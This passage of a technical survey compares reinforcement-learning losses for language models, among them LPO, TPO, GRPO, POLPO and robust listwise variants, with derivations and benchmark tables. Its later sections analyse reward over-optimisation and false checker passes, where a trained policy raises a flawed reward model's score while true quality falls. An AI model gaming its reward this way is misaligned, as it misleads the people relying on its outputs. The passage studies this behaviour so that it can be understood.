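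The forward-KL coefficient for a correct answer is 0.125 − 0.385 = −0.26. The reverse-KL coefficient, which is GRPO's with the sign reversed, is −1.732/8 = −0.22. For a wrong answer, the two coefficients are +0.087 and +0.072. The forward-KL coefficient is 1.2 times the reverse-KL one in both cases because, with only two reward levels, each loss gives all the correct answers one coefficient and all the wrong answers another, and the coefficients must sum to zero. On the first step, the gradients of the two losses therefore point in the same direction within any one group and differ only in magnitude, by a factor that depends on how many answers were correct.

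| Correct answers out of 8 | Target's share on them | Total push, forward KL | Total push, reverse KL and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 99% | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The total push is the absolute value of the sum of the coefficients on the correct answers. GRPO gives the same total push to a prompt with one correct answer as to a prompt with seven. The forward KL gives the first about five times as much as the second, so hard problems account for more of each update.

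The table also shows a flaw in scaling by σ. The target score gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 3.0 if the correct one is the only success in its group, but 2.0 if it is one of four successes. The target gap for the same pair therefore depends on which other answers were sampled, and no single policy can match it in every group. The earlier result that a small K leaves the optimum unbiased assumed a fixed temperature, so it applies to Dr.GRPO's target but not to GRPO's.

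### What LPO adds

LPO computes the target explicitly. For each group it looks for the weights w over the K responses that maximise Σ_k w_k·r_k − τ·KL(w ‖ p_t), where p_t is the policy-implied softmax just before the update. The solution is the familiar tilt,

w_k ∝ p_t(k)·exp(r_k/τ),

and it reduces to softmax(r/τ) when the policy has just written the responses. LPO then takes gradient steps on either KL(w ‖ p_θ) or KL(p_θ ‖ w), samples a new batch and starts again. An entropy bonus, a common addition to reinforcement learning, would merely raise the temperature, from τ to τ + γ for a bonus of weight γ.

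A theorem guarantees progress, but only on the sampled answers. If p_θ matches the target w exactly, the group's softmax-weighted average reward rises by τ times the sum of the KL divergences between w and p_t in both directions. In the example, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.77. An incomplete match reduces the guaranteed gain by at most 2·R_max times the remaining total-variation distance, where R_max bounds the size of the rewards.

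Once p_θ matches the target, LPO's coefficients are zero, while GRPO without clipping would keep raising the probabilities of the correct answers. Before that point, the choice of divergence matters. If the model gave one of the two correct answers zero probability, the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL could be as low as 0.49 nats with the best choice of the remaining probabilities.

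In the published experiments, however, training stays close to the starting point. For mathematics, each iteration samples answers to 256 prompts and makes two updates, one on each half of the batch. Each group therefore gets a single gradient step, and half the groups get theirs before the policy has changed. The clipping is also tight. Qu and colleagues define a response's log-probability as a per-token average, so LPO's scores are per-token averages too. If every token of the correct answers reached the upper clipping limit and every token of the wrong answers reached the lower one, the scores would differ by log(1.2/0.8), or 0.41, whereas the target in the example requires a difference of 2.31. So "exact projection" describes the loss, but the first-step coefficients in the table determine most of what a run does.

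### Raw probabilities or ratios?

TPO uses the same kind of target but places the old policy differently. As Kaddour defines it, p_θ is the softmax of the candidates' raw log-probabilities, and the target is

q_i ∝ p_old(i)·exp(u_i),

where u_i is the reward after standardising within the group, the same number as GRPO's advantage. The loss is again the cross-entropy, with coefficient p_θ(i) − q_i.

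A perfect match under TPO requires log π_θ(y_i|x) = log π_old(y_i|x) + u_i + c for some constant c. LPO, which uses the ratio form, requires log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_old(y_i|x)) = u_i + c, which is the same equation rearranged. The two forms therefore have the same fixed point, but they differ greatly in how strongly they move the policy towards it.

Suppose two responses have log-probabilities of −100 and −110 and standardised scores of −1 and +1, so the better response is the less likely one. In the raw form, the better response has a softmax share of about e^(−10), or 0.00005, and a target share of about e^(−8), or 0.00034, so its coefficient is about 0.0003 in size. In the ratio form, both responses start with a share of 0.5 and the better one has a target of 0.88, so its coefficient is 0.38 in size, more than a thousand times larger.

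The raw form counts the old policy twice, because likely responses are sampled more often and also get more weight in the softmax. With very many samples, the target distribution becomes proportional to π_old² times exp(u). This double counting does not arise when the algorithm scores every action in a short list, as in several of TPO's smaller experiments, so the raw form is the natural choice there.

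The difference is serious for long texts, because two answers of several hundred tokens can easily differ by tens of nats in log-probability, and standardised scores cannot offset such a gap. With one correct answer out of 16, for example, the correct and incorrect answers' scores differ by only 4.1. The raw form would barely change the correct answer's probability unless that answer was among the most probable in its group.

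Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens would largely remove the problem. If both responses in the example have 100 tokens, the averages are −1.0 and −1.1, and the coefficient rises to about 0.40. But averaging changes the fixed point in both TPO and LPO. The average log-ratio must equal u_i + c, so the total log-ratio is |y_i|·(u_i + c), where |y_i| is the number of tokens. The constant no longer cancels between responses of different lengths, and the result is not the tilted target.

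It is unclear which version TPO's language-model runs used. The appendix on those runs gives the optimiser, batch size and hardware but does not mention length. As of April 2026, Kaddour's public code repository covers bandits, image classification and small transformers, but no language-model runs. The runs' good results do not show which version was used either, because the AdamW optimiser rescales small gradients.

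### LPO against policy gradients

Qu and colleagues compared each version of LPO with GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL at the same temperature, using eight responses per prompt. The tasks were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a total), competition mathematics, programming, and geometry problems with diagrams. They tested five combinations of model and task at three temperatures each, for a total of fifteen comparisons.

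On Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single answer, both the forward and the reverse version beat their policy-gradient counterparts in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, so it depends on variety as well as accuracy. On this measure, the forward version beat its counterpart in all 15 comparisons and the reverse version did so in 11. The forward version beat the reverse version in 13.

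These counts come from training curves. The table shows average final scores on the mathematics benchmarks, with Pass@1 first and Pass@k second.

| Model and temperature | Policy gradient | LPO, forward KL | LPO, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO's | 32.5 / 42.1 | 35.3 / 46.1 | 35.0 / 42.3 |
| 1.7B, Dr.GRPO's | 32.2 / 42.2 | 33.4 / 42.5 | 32.9 / 43.9 |
| 1.7B, MaxRL's | 32.4 / 42.8 | 35.0 / 45.6 | 33.6 / 45.0 |
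| 8B, GRPO's | 47.6 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 58.3 | 48.7 / 56.5 |
| 8B, Dr.GRPO's | 49.1 / 60.4 | 49.5 / 59.4 | 47.7 / 56.9 |
| 8B, MaxRL's | 48.6 / 58.2 | 50.5 / 63.1 | 50.6 / 60.3 |

On average the forward version gains 1.9 points of Pass@1 and 2.5 points of Pass@k over policy gradients, and the reverse version gains 1.0 and 0.8. The exception is Dr.GRPO on the 8B model, which beats the reverse version on both measures and the forward version on Pass@k. The scores have no error bars, and two of the four benchmarks behind the Pass@k average have only 30 problems each, so one more solved problem on either moves the average by about 0.8 points. The forward version's lead looks real to me only because it appears across many rows, and the reverse version's lead could easily be noise.

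Another reason to doubt the reverse version's gains is that its curves were practically identical to GRPO's in a separate Countdown test with one update per batch, as the theorem predicts. In the main experiments, only half the groups differ from that case, and only by one small update. Differences in how the two methods apply clipping may also have contributed to the gains.

Other tests mostly favour the forward version. With a 14-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems, it matched GRPO's peak after 70 steps, while GRPO took 200. The reverse version only matched GRPO's Pass@1 but kept a better Pass@k. On Countdown, which was tested with groups of 2 to 32 responses, LPO's advantage over GRPO was largest with small groups. Gains on Countdown also appeared with DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama models. Results outside the training domain were more mixed. After training on mathematics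 at GRPO's temperature, LPO scored 5 points higher than GRPO on ARC-c science questions but 2.5 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 1.6 lower on GPQA.

### Why the forward version keeps more variety

Both versions of LPO generally kept the policy's response entropy higher than policy gradients did, and both led to longer responses. Qu and colleagues credit the forward version's Pass@k to mode coverage, because the forward KL heavily penalises the policy for giving very low probability to an answer that has high probability under the target.

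The one-update test points to something simpler. There, too, the forward version had a better Pass@k than GRPO, although every step started from a uniform softmax and no answer had yet lost its share. With right-or-wrong rewards, the only difference left is the weight on each prompt, and the forward KL gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. Those are the prompts where Pass@k has most room to rise. (Countdown's rewards are not quite binary, because a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.)

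Extra weight on hard prompts does not fully explain the forward version's Pass@k gains in mathematics, which are about as large at MaxRL's temperature as at GRPO's. The weighting should matter most at GRPO's temperature, because the forward KL favours prompts with one success in eight over those with seven in eight by a factor of 5 relative to the policy gradient, compared with 2 at Dr.GRPO's temperature and 1.5 at MaxRL's. Running GRPO with the forward version's prompt weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

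In an ablation of the second softmax, replacing the forward loss with weighted fine-tuning, which normalises only the rewards, severely reduced the 1.7B model's performance on mathematics. At the moment of sampling, each response's coefficient in the gradient of this loss is its forward-LPO coefficient minus 1/K. For summed log-probabilities, the extra term averages to zero over samples, so it adds noise without changing the expected first step. For example, if all eight answers in a group are wrong, weighted fine-tuning makes all of them more likely, while LPO leaves their probabilities unchanged.

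### TPO's results and ablations

TPO's language-model tests compared it with GRPO on two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, with 16 responses per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TPO reached 50% accuracy about ten steps earlier with Qwen3-1.7B, but both methods finished at around 85–87%. On graph colouring with the same model, GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps while TPO reached a score of about 0.96. With the other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the scores were about 0.96 and 0.81. The graph-colouring scores come from training prompts. Both methods also used a learning rate ten times that in LPO's experiments, which may not have suited GRPO.

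The ablations used a much smaller problem, in which a transformer writes eight binary tokens and earns a reward only if the whole sequence is correct. A random guess succeeds once in 256 tries on average, so at the start of training about 90% of groups of 32 samples contain no success. In both TPO and GRPO, these groups contribute nothing to the update on the first pass because all their standardised scores are zero.

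| Responses per group | Final error, TPO | Final error, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 8 | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 32 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| 64 | 0.36% | 5.6% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, and standardising also makes the target sharper when successes are rare, so the table mixes two effects. The figures also vary between experiments. Two other ablations, apparently with the same settings for groups of 32, list a final error of 0.05% for TPO and 6.3% for GRPO.

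TPO was much less sensitive than GRPO to the number of passes over each batch. Its final error stayed below 2.3% with 1 to 16 passes, whereas GRPO's was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with sixteen. TPO's fixed point probably helps, since its gradient fades once the policy reaches the target. In the runs that tracked gradients, TPO's fell to near zero, while GRPO's persisted even after its error had stopped improving.

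Groups with no successes were useful on later passes, because a group with equal rewards pulls the policy back towards the snapshot after other prompts have moved the shared parameters. Removing these groups from GRPO's loss raised its error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Removing the old policy from TPO's target also made learning worse, as did replacing target matching with ordinary score weighting. The temperature mattered little. On a related task, training reached 1% error within 141 steps with values from 0.25 to 2, and took 260 steps with a value of 4. Standardising causes problems when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, as the next section explains.

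TPO and LPO both report that a forward KL on a sampled group beats GRPO, which makes them the closest thing to independent replications of each other. But they used different tasks and different scores inside the softmax, so neither result confirms the other's details.

### Rivals

Shu and colleagues keep the one-sided loss of weighted fine-tuning but refresh the sampler. After fitting the stored responses, the improved policy becomes the next reference and generates new samples. If each round fits exactly, this gives the same sequence of targets as LPO with unlimited samples. Refreshing matters most when successes are rare, since a policy that solves a problem once in 100 tries needs roughly 100 samples to find a solution. In single runs with Qwen models, refreshing improved results.

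Sampling several responses from the same starting point is impractical for agents that act on live systems, because the environment can't be returned to an earlier state. Follow the Winners, a method by de Vries and colleagues, instead stores past attempts in a buffer, draws small random batches from it, and trains on the best few attempts in each batch. A batch of two with one winner is a simple tournament. Like the ranking losses, the method uses only the order of the returns. It roughly matched GRPO and PPO on the puzzle game Sokoban and on a question-answering task with a search engine.

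A program that passes two of three tests is not obviously better than one that passes only the third. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) therefore ranks one response above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Its method, POLPO, maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all complete rankings that agree with these comparisons. If program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3 and C passes only test 1, the only comparison is A above C. Three complete rankings agree with it. When their probabilities are added, B's score cancels, leaving exp(s_A)/(exp(s_A) + exp(s_C)), which is DPO's probability for that pair.

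POLPO scores each response by its log-ratio to a fixed reference policy, summed over tokens, which avoids both the raw form's imbalance and the length problem. It also has no finite target gap. With a single right-or-wrong test, the loss keeps falling as the score gap between correct and wrong answers widens, as it does for sorted rankings.

A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained using POLPO with eight fresh responses per prompt solved 44.7% of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, compared with 42.5% using the better version of GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 67.9% and 66.6%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.5 over three training runs. When the same POLPO loss used a ranking by the share of tests passed, the smaller model scored 42.0% and the larger one 67.4%, so the smaller model's gain seems to depend on leaving some pairs unranked. On one instruction-following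 test, DPO applied to every ranked pair came within 0.3 points of POLPO, and both scored about four points higher than GRPO.

POLPO's advantage was clearest in an artificial task where partial solutions conflict. A small policy had to fill in a three-branch program so that it passed 60 checks. POLPO reached a 90% chance of full success in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. GRPO reached that level within 512,000 programs in 7 of 15 runs when its reward was the share of checks passed, and in none when only full success was rewarded. Yamashita and colleagues cite LPO but do not include it among their baselines. They also note that a group of responses gives their method no training signal unless one response passes every check that another passes and at least one more.

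## What happens when the reward is noisy or wrong?

All the losses so far treat the reward as correct. In practice, a reward differs from a response's true quality by some error, and the effect depends on whether that error repeats. A reward model that overrates long answers gives the same long answer the same inflated score every time, so its error is persistent. Disagreement between raters, or between runs of a judge model, is fresh noise that can average out. But if a dataset scores each response only once, even a random error is persistent for that response, and it averages out only to the extent that the model pools information across similar prompts.

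### Persistent errors become part of the target

Suppose the measured reward is r(x,y) + e(x,y), where r is the true quality and e is a persistent error. Up to normalisation, the tilted target is then

π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)·exp(e(x,y)/β).

A perfect fit reproduces the last factor along with the others, for any K and for either direction of the KL.

Suppose the reference policy gives one kind of faulty answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores it one point above all other answers, which are equally good. At temperature β = 0.1, the target multiplies the faulty answer's odds by e^10, which raises its probability to only 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the factor is e^20 and the probability is 99.8%, so the low reference probability no longer protects the policy.

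Training on a fixed dataset may stop far short of this target. At K = 4, only about four candidate sets in a million contain the faulty answer, so the loss provides almost no direct information about it. Online training removes this protection once the answer becomes common enough to sample. If each round also starts from the previous round's policy, two rounds at a temperature of 0.1 have the same target as one at 0.05.

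### The top score is usually too high

Errors also affect which candidate response scores highest. If K equally good responses have scores with independent standard normal errors, the highest score is too high by an average of 1.03 when K = 4 and 1.77 when K = 16.

The reward temperature determines how much of this error reaches the policy. At β_r = 0.1, the top-scored response usually gets most of the label's probability, so the label-weighted average error is close to 1.03 at K = 4. At β_r = 10, the weighted error is about 0.07, but the labels also reflect little of the real differences in quality.

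If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, then on average the highest-scoring of four responses is 0.73 better than a typical response, and its score overstates its quality by the same amount. At K = 16, both figures are 1.25. A larger K still finds better responses in this example, but half of the apparent improvement is error. When errors have heavier tails than quality, more of the top score's lead comes from error.

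### Fresh noise affects the two losses differently

Let p̂_r be the reward-implied softmax from one noisy scoring of a candidate set. Averaged over many scorings, the forward loss is

−Σ_i E[p̂_r(i)]·log p_θ(i),

which is lowest when p_θ(i) = E[p̂_r(i)]. The average reverse loss is

Σ_i p_θ(i)·log p_θ(i) − Σ_i p_θ(i)·E[log p̂_r(i)].

The logarithm of p̂_r(i) is the noisy reward divided by β_r, minus a normaliser that is the same for every response. The reverse loss is therefore lowest at the softmax of the average rewards, whereas the forward loss is lowest at the average of the probabilities p̂_r(i).

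If the noise has zero mean, the average reverse loss differs from the noise-free loss only by a constant. Its average gradient is therefore correct throughout training, not just at the optimum. The same is true of the squared distance in RPO.

The table gives the score gap that each loss learns for a pair whose true gap is 2, in units of β_r. In the third row, β_r is ten times smaller, so the true gap is 20 and the noise grows with it.

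| Noise in the measured gap | Forward loss | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 1.24 | 2 |
| The same noise, with β_r ten times smaller | 1.7 | 20 |
| 5% of scorings rate the better response 60 too low | 1.6 | −1 |

In the second row, noise lowers the better response's average label from 0.88 to 0.775, which corresponds to a gap of 1.24. Lowering β_r barely increases the forward loss's gap, because the noisy scores put the two responses in the right order only 84% of the time. In the last row, a few very large errors reverse the order under the reverse loss because it averages rewards. The forward loss changes little because labels must be between 0 and 1.

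Shrinking the gaps also makes them inconsistent. With the noise in the second row, the forward loss learns a gap of 2.62 for a true gap of 4, but the gaps it learns for two successive true gaps of 2 add up to only 2.48. No policy can fit all three pairs exactly, so the forward loss's optimum can depend on K even if the noise-free target is realizable. The reverse loss avoids this problem. With hard votes it was the other way round, and pairwise EXO learned inconsistent margins while DPO did not.

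Wang (2025) argues in *ADPO* that the forward KL is robust to noisy labels and the reverse KL is brittle. The derivation supports this for rare, very large errors, but under moderate zero-mean noise the forward loss has a biased optimum and the reverse loss does not. However, the reverse loss has noisier individual steps because its coefficients have no upper limit.

Wang's experiments don't settle the matter, because none of the six methods compared uses the reverse KL. Small networks learned to pick the best of four items from corrupted rewards, and the measure was the probability they gave to the truly best item. With heavy normal noise and 20% outliers, training on graded pairs reached 0.375 without a reference policy and 0.725 with one. The better of two listwise versions reached 0.734. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the reference policy, which Wang had first trained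 on clean data. (The baseline without a reference policy appears as "standard DPO", although DPO normally has one.)

### Standardising enlarges trivial differences

Online methods often divide rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which hides how small a difference was. Kaddour acknowledges this weakness in TPO, giving the example of one response that scores 0.001 while the rest score 0. In a group of 16, standardising puts that response 4.1 standard deviations above the others. If the responses start with equal probabilities, its target probability is 81%, the same as if it had scored 1. Without standardising, at a temperature of 1, its target would be barely above the uniform 6.25%.

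With only two responses, standardising the rewards discards the size of the difference between them. Any two unequal rewards become +1 and −1, so the target is always 0.88 and 0.12. If the responses are equally good but a tiny random error in the reward model gives them different rewards, the policy is still trained to strongly prefer one of them.

For tasks with automatic checks, the danger is a false pass. Suppose that all eight answers in a group are wrong but the checker accepts one of them. Applying the temperatures that Qu and colleagues list for three algorithms gives that answer very different targets:

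| Temperature | Target for the false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 (Dr.GRPO) | 28% |
| Standard deviation of the group (GRPO) | 75% |
| Mean of the group (MaxRL) | 99.8% |

The settings that give the most weight to a rare success also give the most weight to a rare mistake by the checker. If the checker accepts the same wrong answer every time, drawing more samples does not correct the error.

The online version of ADPO instead subtracts the median from each score and divides by the median absolute deviation plus a small constant. This scaling is less sensitive to outliers but handles ties badly. If more than half the scores are equal, the median absolute deviation is zero, and dividing by the small constant alone can turn a lead of 0.001 into an enormous one. A minimum divisor would prevent this, but choosing it would require deciding which differences are too small to matter.

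### When the measured reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the measured reward but lowers true quality. Ji and colleagues looked for it on the dialogue task by varying EXO's two temperatures, β_r and β_π, separately. Lowering either one raised the win rate according to the reward model. But with β_r fixed at 0.1, the win rate according to GPT-4 began to fall once β_π dropped below 0.5, which they interpret as the start of over-optimisation.

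The effective temperature is 0.05 at that turning point and 0.01 at the lowest β_π tested, 0.1. One would expect a persistent error to produce a result in this direction, but the turning point's exact location is uncertain because GPT-4 judged few answers.

The best-of-128 baseline shows a similar divergence between judges. Against the preferred answers in the dialogue dataset, it won 98.2% of comparisons according to the reward model but 63.0% according to GPT-4. EXO won 87.2% and 60.0%, so the baseline's 11-point lead on the reward model shrank to 3 points with GPT-4. Choosing the highest-scoring answer probably explains part of this, because the highest of 128 scores among equally good answers is about 2.6 standard deviations too high if the errors are normal. Disagreement between two imperfect judges would also pull the GPT-4 win rates towards 50%.

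Ji and colleagues report that over-optimisation occurred in their experiments despite the KL penalty. They add that an accurate reward model matters more for EXO and PPO because both are mode-seeking. This is plausible when the policy cannot represent the whole target distribution, since it may then concentrate on a response that the reward model scores too highly. They suggest updating the reward model as the policy changes and accounting for its uncertainty.

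Sun and colleagues measured this more directly, using a reward model as the "true" judge. They trained a second reward model on that judge's preferences and used it for online training with four responses per prompt. The table gives win rates over the starting model on chatbot prompts, according to the true judge.

| Online loss | Model | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
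|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 8B | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| Squared distance | 8B | 77.9% | 57.3% |
| Forward KL | 70B | 85.7% | 52.9% |
| Squared distance | 70B | 78.5% | 52.6% |

During training, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The choice of loss changed results by at most 7 points with the true reward and almost not at all with the learned one, whereas replacing the true reward with the learned one lowered them by 20 to 33 points. Offline DPO, which used the true judge's preferences directly, beat online training with the learned reward by at least 13 points, so the harm from learning a reward model outweighed the benefit of fresh samples. The learned model came from a simple training procedure, and a better procedure would presumably narrow the gap.

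### Training against the worst ranking

One response to unreliable labels is to build doubt into the loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, does this for rankings. It assumes that an adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other, and it minimises the resulting worst-case Plackett–Luce loss:

(1 − ρ)·L_PL(observed ranking) + ρ·L_PL(worst ranking).

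K responses have K! possible rankings, but sorting them by score finds the worst one. The scores in the numerators have the same sum in any order, so only the denominators matter. The denominators are largest when the high-scoring responses remain in the pool for as long as possible, so the worst ranking lists the responses from lowest score to highest.

For two responses, let m be the observed winner's score minus the loser's. When m is positive, the worst ranking is the reverse of the observed one, and the loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. This gives sorted rankings a finite optimum, which they otherwise lack. When m is negative, the observed ranking is already the worst, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The method therefore limits confidence in a label when the model's ranking matches it, but doesn't discount a label that contradicts the model's ranking, even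 if the label is wrong.

The paper tested the loss on UltraFeedback by corrupting some of the training rankings and leaving the test rankings clean. One kind of corruption swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings, and the other moved a lower-ranked response to first place. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

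| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong first place in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong first place in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The correction has a clear benefit only when every ranking has the wrong winner, and doubling ρ removes that benefit. The other differences are around 0.01 and have no error bars. In the last row, switching from DPO to the ordinary listwise loss helps more than adding the correction does, presumably because the remaining responses are still in the right order.

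The paper also tested online training, with a fixed reward model ranking the policy's own responses. Without the correction, the 8B model's win rate over its starting model, as judged by the reward model, was 67.2% for K = 2 and 65.6% for K = 4. With the correction set to ρ = 0.05, the win rates were 69.5% and 71.9%. Win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, also rose with the correction, from 25.0% to 27.7% for K = 2 and from 23.8% to 28.9% for K = 4. The gains depended on tuning, since ρ = 0.02 worked best for a 0.6-billion-parameter model but did little for the 8B model.

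The paper attributes these gains to noise in the reward model's rankings. But a fixed reward model's errors are mostly persistent, and the correction raised scores from both that reward model and GPT-4. The extra regularisation may simply have made training more effective, so these results are weak evidence that the method prevents over-optimisation.
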